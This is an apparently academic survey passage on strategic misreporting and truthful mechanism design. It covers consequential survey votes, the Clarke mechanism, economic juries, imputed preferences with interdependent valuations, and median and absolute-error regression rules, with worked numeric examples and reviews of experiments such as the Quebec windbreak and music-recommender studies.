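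Many studies of "hypothetical bias" compare people who have to pay for something with people who only imagine paying, and find that the second group is more generous. Carson and Groves call such tests "completely useless" for judging consequential surveys. They have a point, but it conveniently lets defenders of survey valuation set aside much of the unfavourable evidence. It also makes Carson and Groves's account harder to refute, unless researchers measure whether respondents believed that their answers mattered.

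### Why a yes-or-no question can be truthful

Vossler and colleagues draw four conditions from the 2007 paper that together make honesty the best answer:

1. Respondents care about the outcome.
2. The authority can make everyone pay if the project goes ahead.
3. The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project.
4. An extra yes vote never makes the project less likely, and sometimes makes it more likely.

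The proof is short. Let U₁ be a respondent's utility if the project goes ahead, including its cost to them, and U₀ their utility if it doesn't. Let P(yes) and P(no) be the chances that it goes ahead after each vote, given what everyone else does. The expected gain from voting yes rather than no is

[P(yes) − P(no)] × (U₁ − U₀).

The first factor is never negative, so respondents can't do better by voting against their own preference about the project, whatever the others do. The question is therefore strategyproof.

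Suppose a new bus line would cost each household $50 a year in tax. A resident who values it at $80 should vote yes, and so should one who values it at $500. The second resident wants the line much more but has no way to exaggerate that. Their votes therefore show only that the line is worth at least $50 to each of them, so researchers have to vary the price between respondents and question many people to estimate an average value.

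Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, note that answering honestly remains the best strategy even if the authority polls only a random sample, treats the vote as advice, or may ignore the vote, provided there is some chance that it won't.

The inference model can still give respondents a reason to misreport, however, because the fourth condition applies to the estimate that the authority acts on. In the straight-line model, the respondent at 10 km had a negative weight when the population lived 2 km out on average. If an authority used such a model to estimate support for a project, a supporter at 10 km should vote no, because a yes would lower the estimate, even though the question on the form would be the same as before.

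### Where distortion comes in

Making the payment voluntary breaks the second condition. People who like the idea of a wildlife fund have reason to say in a survey that they would donate, since that makes a fundraising drive more likely and they can decide later whether to give. When the drive comes, they may leave the giving to others. Carson and Groves therefore expect surveys to overstate the fund's value and actual donations to understate it. Consumer surveys have a similar problem. Saying yes to a new product may help bring it to market without obliging the respondent to buy it. If the product is already on sale, respondents have reason to seem sensitive to price, in the hope of lowering it.

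A yes-or-no vote can also misrepresent a voter's preference if it affects later offers. Carson and colleagues mention referendums on school funding, where a defeated proposal may return in a smaller version. A voter who prefers the first proposal to no increase, but would like the smaller one even better, may do best to vote no. The Deepwater Horizon survey also had to keep its question separate from other decisions. A respondent who suspected that the answers would determine an oil company's bill, and not their own taxes, would have had a reason to vote yes at any price.

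Open-ended questions again let respondents exaggerate, as the bus respondents could. Suppose someone values a programme at $30 but expects it to cost them $50. Reporting $30 might help it go ahead, so they should report zero. Carson and Groves think this explains why open-ended surveys often get many answers of zero, although some people who answer zero may simply not want the programme.

With three or more options, a respondent's best answer can depend on how others choose. Suppose someone likes option C best, then the status quo, then option B. If they expect few others to choose C, they may do better to choose the status quo and help keep B out. Honesty is still best for a respondent who has no idea how the others will choose, at least when the most popular option wins, but few people are that uninformed. Those who misreport tend to pick their second choice, so the distortion doesn't look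 like random noise, and an analyst could easily mistake it for genuine variety in tastes.

Asking several yes-or-no questions brings back some of the same problems. A respondent who has seen a programme offered at $20 may refuse it at $40, even if it is worth $60 to them, because they now believe the authority could provide it for less.

### Do real votes follow the theory?

The theory does fairly well in cases that resemble its ideal. Carson and Groves cite a survey about water supply in Rhode Island that preceded a binding referendum. At a price of $250, 48% supported the proposal in the survey and 46% in the referendum.

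Carson and colleagues ran a more direct test at a sports-card show in Tucson in 2001. Groups voted on whether every member would buy, at a fixed price, a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive baseball games. The majority's decision applied to everyone. The experimenters varied the chance that the vote would count, and in some groups they linked the vote to a second way of getting the stub.

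Carson and Groves report that the share voting yes didn't depend on the chance that the vote would count, as long as that chance was above zero. When it was zero, more people voted yes. Linking the vote to a second offer also changed how people voted, so people could respond to a strategic opportunity when the experimenters made it obvious.

Vossler and colleagues studied a less tidy situation, closer to an ordinary policy survey. In 2009 they recruited 220 adults in Quebec City, mostly through university mailing lists, to vote on planting rows of trees on farmland. Each participant voted on 12 projects, which differed in length, width, location and cost, from C$10 to C$75 per person. The researchers told everyone that they would pass the results on to policymakers, and randomly assigned participants to one of four treatments:

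- **Independent lottery (58 people).** A die picked one of the 12 projects. Its chance of going ahead was the share of participants who had voted for it, and if it did, everyone paid.
- **Pooled lottery (55 people).** Every vote put a poker chip in a bag, and a single draw decided which project, if any, went ahead. The odds were the same as in the first treatment, but it was harder to see that the votes were independent of each other.
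- **Undisclosed rule (52 people).** Participants knew that they might have to pay, but not how their votes would decide it.
- **No payment (55 people).** No project could follow directly from the votes, as in a typical survey.

The three groups that might have to pay gave statistically indistinguishable valuations, and the fourth group gave higher ones. For a windbreak 600 metres long and three rows wide, the average valuation was C$45.05 in the first group and C$59.63 in the fourth, or 32% more.

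The researchers also asked participants how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the no-payment group, 25 of the 55 answered "weakly" or less. Without those 25, the group's valuations no longer differed significantly from those of the paying groups. The inflated answers therefore seem to have come mainly from people who thought their choices hardly mattered, whereas one would expect the opposite if people exaggerated to influence the decision.

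This is encouraging for surveys, but only 30 people remained in the no-payment group, and a test with so few could miss a moderate difference. The researchers also didn't assign beliefs at random. People who expect the government to listen may differ in other ways from those who don't, although a statistical check showed no sign that these differences explained the result.

### Steering a recommender system

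Users of recommender systems have an unusually direct stake, since their clicks affect what the system later suggests. To test whether people act on this, Cen and colleagues built a music player. They recruited 750 participants, 657 of whom remained after exclusions, to listen to songs in two five-minute sessions.

The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give particular weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give weight to listening time. The rest got no hint. The player chose all the songs in these sessions at random, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people believed.

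Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session on average, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the other controls. Participants given the hint that likes counted rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those given the hint that listening time counted.

These effects are large for a few words of instruction, but more feedback isn't necessarily false feedback. Someone who rates 12 songs sincerely is more helpful than someone who rates six. Comparing the two halves of the sample mostly suggests that people work harder when the prediction is for them than when their data describe the public.

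Participants could also have treated the hints as plain instructions. If they were steering their recommendations, the hints should have had a larger effect on those who were going to receive recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They defend their interpretation by pointing out that people who heard about listening time gave *fewer* likes than those who got no hint, although the hint didn't mention likes.

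The clearest evidence of actual misreporting comes from the participants' own accounts. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described steering algorithms in their everyday lives, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% is an average over ten runs in which ChatGPT classified the answers, and the results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

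Most of this steering concerns people's own recommendations, but some involves the third kind of stake. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms. They found that 68 had interacted with content to change their own recommendations and 20 had done so to change other people's, usually to promote creators or causes they supported. The 20 rises to 32 if we also count people who avoided content to change others' recommendations. That figure may be somewhat high, since at least one of the avoiders quoted seems to have just wanted to stay away from politics.

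### How many respondents think like this?

A sceptic could reply that ordinary respondents don't calculate how much their answers count, and the Quebec experiment gives this some support. When the researchers asked participants whether thoughts about other people's votes had affected their own, only one of the 55 in the no-payment group said yes. Among those who might have to pay under an undisclosed rule, 13 of 52 said yes, but most of them said it had affected only one or two votes. Vossler and colleagues suspect that the task was too complicated, and the policy process too opaque, for most people to notice a chance to vote strategically.

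People also misreport when honesty is their best strategy. In some experiments, researchers assign each participant a value for the good so they can tell whether a vote is truthful. Carson and Groves describe one in which only about half of the participants voted in line with their assigned value, while 41% understated it and 12% overstated it. They accept that such mistakes are more common than economists tend to assume, and that their own theory omits them.

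Respondents can exaggerate with only a rough guess about how their answers will be used. The lone bus respondent might guess that a higher answer means a higher budget, and a music listener that a thumbs-up brings more of the same. Such simple exaggeration is probably much more common than the indirect kind, such as overrating the bus to lower someone else's imputed opinion of the tram. How much people exaggerate is also likely to depend on the subject. Few people in Quebec had strong feelings about rows of trees, and Vossler and colleagues warn that their reassuring result may not carry over to hotly debated topics, where people have entrenched views and distrust the policymakers.

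## Payments that make a sampled respondent truthful

An authority that wants to know how much people value a project, not just whether they would vote for it, has to make exaggeration costly. Under the Clarke mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each person pays for the loss their answer causes others. This works well when people answer only for themselves. When an answer is also used to estimate the preferences of people who weren't asked, the charge has to be modified to keep respondents truthful, and sometimes no modification works.

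### The Clarke mechanism

Dana, Eric and Fay are deciding whether to build a bus shelter on their street. Each has already subtracted their share of the cost. The shelter is worth $50 to Dana, and Eric and Fay would each be $20 worse off with it. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Each person states a net value, which may be negative.
2. They build the shelter if the three values add up to zero or more.
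3. For each person, they add up the other two values. If the other two alone would have led to the same decision, that person pays nothing.
4. If the other two alone would have led to the opposite decision, the person is *pivotal* and pays the amount by which the other two preferred it.

With honest answers the total is $10, so they build the shelter. Without Dana the total would be −$40, so she pays $40 and is still $10 better off. Without Eric the total would be $30 and they would still build the shelter, so he pays nothing. Fay also pays nothing.

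Dana can't reduce her charge, because it depends only on what Eric and Fay say. If she answers $100, she still pays $40. If she answers $30, the shelter fails and she loses her $10 gain. Eric could block the shelter by answering −$40, but he would then be pivotal and pay $30 to avoid a loss of $20.

In general, let v be a person's true value and x the sum of the others' answers. If x is negative, getting the project costs this person −x, which is worth paying if v + x is positive. If x is positive, blocking the project costs x, which is worth paying if v + x is negative. Either way, the person wants the project when v + x is positive. An honest answer gives exactly that result, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

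The mechanism isn't group-strategyproof, because Eric and Fay can block the shelter for free by both answering −$100. Neither is pivotal, since removing either one's answer still leaves a total of −$50. Dana's $40 also can't simply go to Eric and Fay, who would then have a reason to answer in whatever way made her pay more.

### Why it helps to ask fewer people

The mechanism ensures that honesty is never worse than lying, but the advantage may be tiny. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, worked out how this advantage shrinks as more people answer. Suppose someone whose true value is v considers giving a lower answer, w. The two answers lead to different decisions only if the sum x of the others' answers lies between −v and −w. As more people answer, the likely range of x grows while the width of that interval stays the same, so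 x is less likely to fall inside it.

If the n other answers are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected gain from telling the truth is roughly

(v − w)² / (2σ√(2πn))

for large n. Take someone who values a project at $50 and thinks of answering zero, and let σ also be $50. Honesty is worth about $1 to them if 100 others answer, 10 cents if 10,000 do, and one cent if a million do. When the others lean clearly to one side, the gain falls much faster, because their sum is then hardly ever close to zero.

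Few people will think hard about a bus line for one cent. In Green and Laffont's model, respondents don't initially know their own value, but each can learn it with some effort. Those who don't make the effort answer zero, the middle of what they consider possible. The others learn their value and report it truthfully. As the sample grows, learning is worthwhile only for people who can do it with less and less effort. Asking fewer people makes each of them more likely to be pivotal, which restores the incentive to learn.

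Asking too few people increases sampling error. In the model, a larger sample has a smaller share of informed respondents but a larger number of them, so the estimate still improves. The best sample size balances this improvement against the total effort respondents make. For the distributions of effort that Green and Laffont studied, the best sample gives a better expected result than asking everyone, though a worse one than if people knew their values without effort. The model somewhat favours large samples because it assumes the planner can recognise and ignore uninformed answers. Green and Laffont note that if those answers looked like any others, the best sample size could almost stop growing, however large the population.

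Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, found another reason to keep samples small. They used a related mechanism, by Theodore Groves, that pays every respondent the sum of the others' stated values if the project goes ahead. The total subsidy grows with the square of the sample size. Under the pessimistic assumption that all of this money is wasted, the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In their simulations, when the planner had no initial leaning either way, the best sample was 238 people for a population of one million and 1,300 for 100 million.

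### Economic juries

Thirty years later, McFadden's *The Human Side of Mechanism Design* (2007) developed the idea into what he called economic juries, samples of people whose answers influence economic policy. He gave four reasons for using a jury instead of asking everyone. The payments that keep people honest generally don't balance, but if only a jury receives them, the planner can pass the difference on to everyone else. Many people wouldn't answer a survey of the whole population, so the respondents would be self-selected, whereas random sampling and a participation fee give the planner some control over who answers. Members of a small jury, questioned separately, have less opportunity to collude. Finally, people often ignore very small probabilities, so in a large group they may ignore the chance of being pivotal.

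To find the best jury size, McFadden adds up two losses per member of the population. Questioning J jurors at C dollars each costs CJ/N when N people share the bill. Sampling error costs about fσ²/2J, where σ² is the variance of people's values and f measures how likely the project's cost per head is to fall close to its average value, so that a small error could change the decision. The sum is smallest when

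J = √(N f σ² / 2C).

A population four times as large therefore needs a jury only twice as large.

In McFadden's example, 240,000 people value a project at anything from $0 to $100, and its cost per head may lie anywhere in the same range. Half the people contacted agree to take part for a fee of about $5, which brings the total cost to $75 per juror. The formula then gives a jury of 115, with an expected loss of about 7 cents per head. This assumes that the planner can correct for differences between those who take part and those who refuse. McFadden suggests varying the fee randomly between $4 and $6 to see how the answers change.

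In the other version, which is the worst case for non-participation, the planner knows only that the values of people who refuse lie between $0 and $100, and imputes $50 to each of them. The planner therefore wants very few refusals. The best fee is $170, which persuades 92.5% to take part and brings the cost to $235 per juror. At that cost the best jury has only 65 members, and the expected loss is 20 cents per head, about 1.6% of what the population gains from a perfectly informed decision.

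McFadden (2009), in *The human side of mechanism design*, explains that a jury of 65 can serve a town of 240,000 because even a small sample usually gets a clear-cut decision right, and a mistake in a close one does little harm. But the calculation assumes honest answers. It also omits the weaker incentives in larger juries, and including them would make the best jury even smaller.

McFadden compares two ways of getting those honest answers. One is a jury version of the Clarke mechanism. Jurors state their values, and the project goes ahead if the average is at least the cost per head. If it does, each juror pays the jury's combined share of the cost, minus what the others said the project was worth to them. Suppose the cost is $20 per head and the other two members of a three-person jury say $15 and $18. The third would pay $60 − $33 = $27, and the project goes ahead only if the third says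 at least $27, so the third juror does best by answering honestly.

The alternative, which Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal adapted from an auction method, resembles a referendum. Each juror names the highest cost per head at which they would vote for the project. The planner later reveals the actual cost per head. The more jurors who would have voted for the project at that cost, the more likely it is to go ahead, and if it does, everyone pays that cost. Jurors do best to answer honestly, for the same reason as in a yes-or-no vote with consequences. But as in a vote, a majority can oppose a project whose average value exceeds its cost. If a project costs $20 per head and three jurors value it at $60, $15 and $15, the average value is $30, but two of the three vote against it.

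In the experiments McFadden reviews, people in small untrained juries often didn't tell the truth under the Clarke version. They told the truth much more often when the experimenters trained them and explained the payoffs in detail. There was some sign that larger juries did worse. Small trained juries did well under the referendum version, which McFadden thinks is probably easier to understand. People tend to bid honestly in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. These auctions are purely competitive, whereas decisions about public projects also involve ideas about fairness and cooperation.

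Surveys rarely have the time for training or the money for strong incentives. McFadden explains how to design these mechanisms but doubts that they would give more reliable answers in surveys than a hypothetical question that appeals to people's honesty.

### When an answer also speaks for other people

Both of McFadden's mechanisms treat all jurors alike, but an inference model often gives respondents unequal weight. Suppose the town from the bus-budget example is considering a night bus. It samples and imputes as it did for the budget, so one respondent represents all 200 residents of the small district and nine represent the 800 in the large one. The town will start the service if the total net value is zero or more. The nine answer −$2 on average, which comes to −$1,600 for their district. If the respondent from the small district answers w, the town's total is 200w − 1,600, so the service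 starts if w is at least $8.

Suppose the night bus is really worth $5 to the lone respondent, so an honest answer would stop it. To work out the Clarke charge, the town hall might add up the stated and imputed values of the other 999 residents. If the respondent answers $9, this sum is 199 × 9 − 1,600 = $191. The false answer hides the harm the bus would do to the others, who now appear to want it. The respondent therefore isn't pivotal, pays nothing and gets a service worth $5 for free.

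The town hall could instead ignore the neighbours and charge the respondent the large district's entire $1,600 loss. But a respondent who values the bus at $10 would then answer less than $8 to avoid the charge, even though the town's estimate favours the service.

The charge that works is $1,600 divided by 200, or $8. More generally, let k be the number of people for whom a respondent's answer counts, and let X be the total from everyone else's answers, so that the project goes ahead if

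kw + X ≥ 0.

If the respondent's answer changes the decision, they pay |X|/k. They therefore want the project if v + X/k ≥ 0, or equivalently kv + X ≥ 0, so an honest answer is best whatever the others say. The payment is divided by k because the respondent receives only one person's benefit from an answer that counts k times.

The repair also works for the bus budget itself. Suppose that a budget x units away from a resident's ideal costs that resident x² cents, and that the nine respondents all have an ideal of 40. If the lone respondent honestly answers 60, the budget is 44 instead of 40. This costs the 800 residents of the large district 16 cents each, a total of 12,800 cents. Dividing that total by 200 gives the lone respondent's charge, 64 cents. An answer of 100 would raise the budget to 52. The respondent's own loss would fall by 192 cents, from 256 to 64, but the charge would rise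 by 512 cents, from 64 to 576.

A town hall can also add a known constant to the total. Green and Laffont normally require the planner to follow the sample and disregard earlier beliefs about the population, because departing from the rule would destroy the incentive to be honest. But a footnote to *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* shows that the planner can shift the approval threshold by a fixed amount and keep answers honest by adjusting the subsidies to match. Under the Clarke charge, a constant A changes |X|/k to |X + A|/k. The $50 that McFadden's planner imputes to each person who refuses is such a constant.

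Scaling can't fix a negative weight, such as that of a respondent at 10 km when the average resident lives 2 km out. A higher answer from that respondent makes the project *less* likely. For people at 10 km to answer honestly, those who value the project little would have to get it while those who value it highly went without. No charge can produce that outcome, because someone who values the project at $10 would pay any charge that someone who values it at $5 would pay.

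### Weights that depend on the respondent's answers

Survey weights and ordinary regression weights are fixed in the necessary sense if they depend only on characteristics the pollster can check. Suppose the town hall instead asks the lone respondent how often they take the bus. It assumes that a frequent rider speaks for all 200 residents of the district and an occasional rider for only 100, and in the second case it imputes a value of zero to the other 100. The nine still contribute −$1,600, so the scaled charge is now $8 for a frequent rider and $16 for an occasional one.

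If an occasional rider values the night bus at $12, it should fail, because 100 × 12 is less than 1,600. If they claim to be a frequent rider, the town's total is 200 × 12 − 1,600 = $800, and they get the bus for $8.

No other set of charges solves this. Whatever charges the town hall sets, the respondent can look for the cheapest answers that bring the project about and the cheapest answers that stop it. Call the difference between these two charges p. It may depend on what other people said, but for this respondent it is a single number, and they want the project if v is greater than p. How often they really ride the bus makes no difference to that choice. An honest rule must therefore use the same cutoff for frequent and occasional riders with the same v. But if z stands for the answer about riding, the town's estimate requires the cutoff

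−X / k(z),

which is $8 for one kind of rider and $16 for the other. The two requirements agree only if X is zero or the weight doesn't depend on z. Matrix factorization runs into the same problem, since a person's position, and therefore their influence on others, depends on answers about items they may not care about.

The weight can safely vary with the answer to the main question if a higher stated value always raises the town's total, because the town hall can then charge the respondent the lowest answer that would have been enough for the bus to run. But suppose the town hall suspects exaggeration and halves the weight of any answer above $12. An answer of $10 then contributes $2,000 and the bus runs, while an answer of $15 contributes only $1,500 and it doesn't. Someone with a true value of $15 would answer $10, and no charge could deter them without also deterring a person whose value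 really is $10.

Green and Laffont raise a version of this problem at the end of *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*. People who find it easy to learn their own value might systematically want different things from those who don't, which would bias the estimate. The planner could pay everyone in a small subsample to find out their value, measure the bias there, and correct the answers from the main sample. Green and Laffont remark, without a proof, that truth-telling would then generally no longer be a dominant strategy in the subsample. The cutoff argument suggests this is because someone in the subsample can change how the planner interprets everyone else's answers, and a charge based on their own stated value doesn't account for this effect. The planner also couldn't be sure that the people who were paid had actually worked out their value.

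### Interdependent valuations

Auction theorists have studied this difficulty as *interdependent valuations*, where one person's private information affects what something is worth to another. For example, one oil company's test well may help show what a drilling licence is worth to its rival. Imputation creates a similar dependence in the planner's calculations, because the value attributed to 199 neighbours depends on one respondent's private tastes.

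Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, show that an auction with the right payments can still give the licence to whoever values it most, under two main conditions. Each bidder's information must fit into a single number, and when two bidders tie for the highest value, each one's number must affect their own value more than the rival's. As in charging for the lowest sufficient answer, the winner pays an amount based on the lowest value with which they would still have won.

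In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, two drillers want a licence, and only one of them knows how much oil there is. Oil sells for 4 per unit. The informed driller has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, and the rival has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. If there are 0.8 units, the licence is worth 0.6 to the informed driller and 0.4 to the rival. If there are 1.5 units, it is worth 2 and 2.5. The rival should therefore get the larger field, but the informed driller could keep it by reporting 0.8. To prevent this, the planner must pay the informed driller at least 2 more for a report of 1.5 than for a report of 0.8. But then an informed driller who had found 0.8 units would also report 1.5, because an extra 2 is better than a licence worth 0.6. This is the same problem as with the negative weight, since the planner wants the informed driller to have the licence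 only when it is worth less to them.

In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, each driller knows their own fixed cost and the amount of oil in one half of the field. A driller who expects 10 units and has a cost of 4 will bid the same as one who expects 12 units and has a cost of 6, because oil minus cost is 6 for both. If the rival's cost is 5, the first driller should win and the second should lose, but no auction can distinguish between them. The same problem arose with the frequent and occasional riders who valued the night bus equally.

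*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) extends these results from auctions to any choice among alternatives, including public projects. It proves that if someone has information that affects another person's value for an alternative but not their own, no payments can make honesty even an equilibrium while always leading to the best decision. The proof excludes cases where the alternative is always best or never best. The paper also notes that paying someone the value others receive doesn't make them honest if the planner calculates that value from the person's own report. The town hall made essentially this mistake when it valued the night bus for the other 999 residents.

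Trouble can arise even if people care about everything they know. Suppose a respondent has separate information about each alternative, and that one more unit of information about alternative A raises their own value by a_A and the total for society by s_A, and similarly for B. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's linear model, honesty and the best decision are compatible only if

a_A / a_B = s_A / s_B

for every pair of alternatives that could both be chosen. Private values satisfy this condition, but it almost never holds otherwise. With imputed preferences, each a is 1 and each s is the respondent's weight. A fixed weight therefore meets the condition if it is the same for all competing projects. A town choosing between a night bus and a tram can't count someone 200 times on the bus and 100 times on the tram. When each person's information is a single number, the condition is much looser: the alternatives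 only have to come in the same order when ranked by a as when ranked by s.

These impossibility results apply only to rules that always choose the alternative with the highest total value. The town hall could get honest answers if it stopped asking about bus use and gave all lone respondents the same weight, but its estimate would be worse. Jehiel and Moldovanu do not require the payments to balance, so more money wouldn't help. But their results about information with several parts assume that each person's information is independent of everyone else's. That assumption fits poorly here, since a model can impute preferences only if people's preferences are related.

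Better results may be possible when people's information is correlated. *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2003) gives conditions under which extra payments to the bidders make a modified second-price auction efficient, even if each bidder's information has several parts. Payments can exploit the correlation by depending on how a person's answer compares with other people's. However, Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that such schemes may need very large payments when the correlation is weak, and a lone respondent has few similar people to be compared with.

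Even where payments work, the guarantee is usually weaker than under the original Clarke mechanism. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that under the strongest available standard, honesty is the best answer only if the others are honest too. A driller who relies on a rival's false test results may pay too much for a licence. The lone bus respondent avoids this problem because they know what the night bus is worth to them. With fixed weights, only the town hall needs the other answers, and honesty remains the best answer whatever the others say.

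### Imputing a person's value only from other people's answers

A partial remedy is to prevent each person's answer from affecting the value imputed to them. Random-sampling auctions do this for prices. Suppose a seller can supply any number of copies of a film. The seller splits the bidders at random into two groups, works out the most profitable price from each group's bids, and offers that price to the other group. If one group bids $3, $5, $5 and $8, the most profitable price is $5, which three of them would pay, so the seller offers the film to the other group at $5. Bidders can't change the price they face by changing their own bids, so they can do no better than bid what the film is worth to them.

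An analyst can treat imputed preferences in the same way, predicting each person's preference with a model fitted to everyone else's answers. This *leave-one-out* imputation removes the motive to misreport for respondents who care only about the prediction for themselves, but it can be very inaccurate for unusual people. In the straight-line model, the respondent at 10 km has a true ideal budget of 60. A line fitted to the honest answers of the four respondents nearest the centre predicts 10 for that person. The prediction was 56 when the person's own answer was included.

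If respondents care about the common outcome, leave-one-out imputation doesn't remove the motive to lie. Almost all of the lone respondent's weight comes from the 199 neighbours, whose preferences the town hall has to impute from someone else's answer.

Basing each respondent's weight on the other respondents' answers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the town hall does this with answers about how often people take the bus. Nobody can then increase their own weight, but a supporter of the night bus could answer in a way that reduces its opponents' weights. The total from the others is now X(z), so the cutoff −X(z)/k still depends on what the respondent says.

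In auctions with interdependent valuations, the seller can pick some bidders at random, bar them from winning, and use their information to help decide who among the rest should win. The excluded bidders have nothing to gain from lying. In *Interdependent Public Projects*, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022) found that the same method works for public projects if the authority can keep people out, as with a library or a swimming pool. Under a condition that limits how strongly different people's pieces of information reinforce each other, their mechanism guarantees at least a quarter of the highest possible total value.

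The same condition doesn't help if the authority can't exclude anyone. Cohen and colleagues construct a case with m possible projects in which no rule that is truthful for every outcome of its random draws can guarantee more than 1/m of the best total, which the authority could match by picking a project at random.

A town can bar its respondents from using a new swimming pool, but it cannot exclude them from the effects of a tax or a flood barrier. It could instead question people in a similar town nearby. They would have no stake in the decision and therefore no reason to lie, but they would also have little reason to think carefully about their answers.

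## Fitting rules that reward honest answers without payment

Charging respondents for their answers is awkward in a survey and often impossible on a website. A designer who can't use payments can still choose how to turn answers into predictions and decisions, and under some rules respondents gain nothing by lying. These rules work well when each respondent cares about a single number, such as a shared budget or their own prediction, but mostly fail when respondents care about what a model predicts for other people.

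### Medians and single-peaked preferences

Without payments, no useful rule is truthful for every kind of preference, so designers have to assume something about what people want. They usually assume that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each respondent has an ideal value and likes an outcome less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. Someone whose ideal bus budget is 60 prefers 55 to 50 and 65 to 70, but could rank 50 and 65 either way.

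For such people the median is strategyproof and the mean is not, as in the example of the five residents who each named a budget. With an even number of answers, the analyst must choose in advance between the lower and the upper of the two middle answers, because averaging them would bring back some of the incentive to exaggerate.

Chen and colleagues build on a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin. He showed in 1980 that every strategyproof rule that treats n respondents alike takes the median of their n answers and n + 1 fixed values, called *phantoms*. Suppose a town has five respondents and a current budget of 45. It could put two phantoms at 45 and two at each end of the scale. The budget then changes only if at least four of the five want to move it in the same direction.

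Moulin's result also gives a simple test for any rule that produces one number. Hold everyone else's answers fixed, and let r be the remaining respondent's answer. The rule is strategyproof for that person exactly when the outcome is

med(r, l, h),

where l and h may depend on the other answers but not on r. Between the two limits, the outcome equals the respondent's answer. Beyond them, it stays at the nearer limit.

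### Taking a median of imputed preferences

The town hall from the bus-budget example might try to stop exaggeration by replacing the mean of all 1,000 stated and imputed preferences with their median. Suppose the nine respondents in the large district want 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60, which averages 40, and the lone respondent in the small district wants 60 as before. If the town hall still imputes district means, 791 of the 1,000 values equal the mean of the nine answers, so the median also equals that mean, whatever the other values are.

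The respondent whose ideal is 50 can exploit this by answering 100, which raises the mean of the nine answers, and with it the budget, from 40 to about 45.6. The decision rule is strategyproof for people who state their own preferences, but it also receives 791 imputed values that a single respondent can raise.

Changing only the imputation step doesn't work either. If the town hall imputes district medians and then averages everything, the budget is 0.2a + 0.8m, where a is the lone respondent's answer and m is the median of the nine. The lone respondent can still add 8 to the budget by answering 100 instead of 60.

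The whole chain from answer to outcome must pass the med(r, l, h) test. One way to do this is to impute values that each have this form as a function of each answer, then choose the median of the values. The outcome then has the same form because a median selects one of the values. Imputing district medians and then taking the overall median would qualify, but the outcome would always be the large district's median, and the small district's answers would never affect it.

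Copying answers works better here. Before anyone answers, the town hall assigns each unsampled resident to a respondent from the same district, and later imputes that respondent's answer to them. Each of the nine answers then counts about 89 times, and the lone respondent's counts 200 times. With honest answers, the median of the 1,000 values is 45, and the respondent who wants 50 can't raise it by answering 100. The small district still has some influence, because the median would be 40 without it. Like any median rule, though, this one protects only the budget, not the published estimates of what other people want.

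### Fitting a line by absolute errors

Most research on strategyproof regression assumes that each person cares only about the prediction made for them. The characteristics used for prediction are public, and people can misreport only their answers.

Least squares can reward lying even in the simplest case. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, give an example with two people whose true values are 2 and 0, and a model that predicts the same number for both. Least squares predicts 1 if both are honest, but if the first person reports 4, it predicts 2, their true value. The same problem arises with any loss that grows faster than linearly with the size of the error, unless the model is flexible enough to fit everyone exactly. Adding a penalty to keep the coefficients small, as in ridge regression, doesn't solve the problem.

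Minimising the sum of *absolute* errors does remove it. Dekel and colleagues prove that this is group-strategyproof for lines and for many other kinds of model, provided the analyst has a fixed way of breaking ties. Their proof starts from a coalition whose lies change the fitted line without making any of its members worse off, and shows that this is impossible:

1. Each liar's new prediction is at least as close to their true value as the old one. So wherever a liar's prediction changes, the true value lies on the same side of the old line as the new line does.
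2. Without changing the result, we can suppose that each liar reported exactly the value the new line predicts for them. Their false answer is then on that side of the old line too.
3. Move the old line a tiny distance towards the new one. For each liar, the absolute error falls by the same amount whether we measure it from the truth or from the lie.
4. The old line was the best fit to the true answers of the coalition and the reports of everyone else, so this small move can't reduce the total error. By step 3, it can't reduce the total for the false answers either.
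5. Absolute error is convex, so if a small move towards the new line doesn't help, going all the way doesn't help. The old line therefore fits the false answers just as well, and the tie-breaking rule picks it again.

Step 3 fails for squared errors, where a more distant answer pulls harder on the line.

In the town hall's straight-line model, for example, suppose respondents live 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 km from the centre and their ideals are 46, 42, 38, 34 and 60. Under least squares, the respondent at 10 km gets a prediction of 56 and has to answer 64.3 to get 60. The line with the smallest total absolute error passes through the honest answers at 2 km and 10 km, so this respondent gets 60 by answering honestly. The respondent at 1 km gets a prediction of 39.75, well below their ideal of 46, but can't improve it, because a higher answer doesn't move the line and a lower one can only reduce their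 prediction.

### Other truthful lines

Perote Peña and Perote Peña (2003), in *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression*, had already proposed an alternative to using absolute errors: a family of rules that draw a line using medians of the angles between pairs of points. Their 2004 journal article stated conditions under which these rules were supposed to be strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and two counterexamples. In one, a person with a true value of 3 gets a prediction of 1 by answering honestly and a closer prediction of 1.8 by reporting 1.8.

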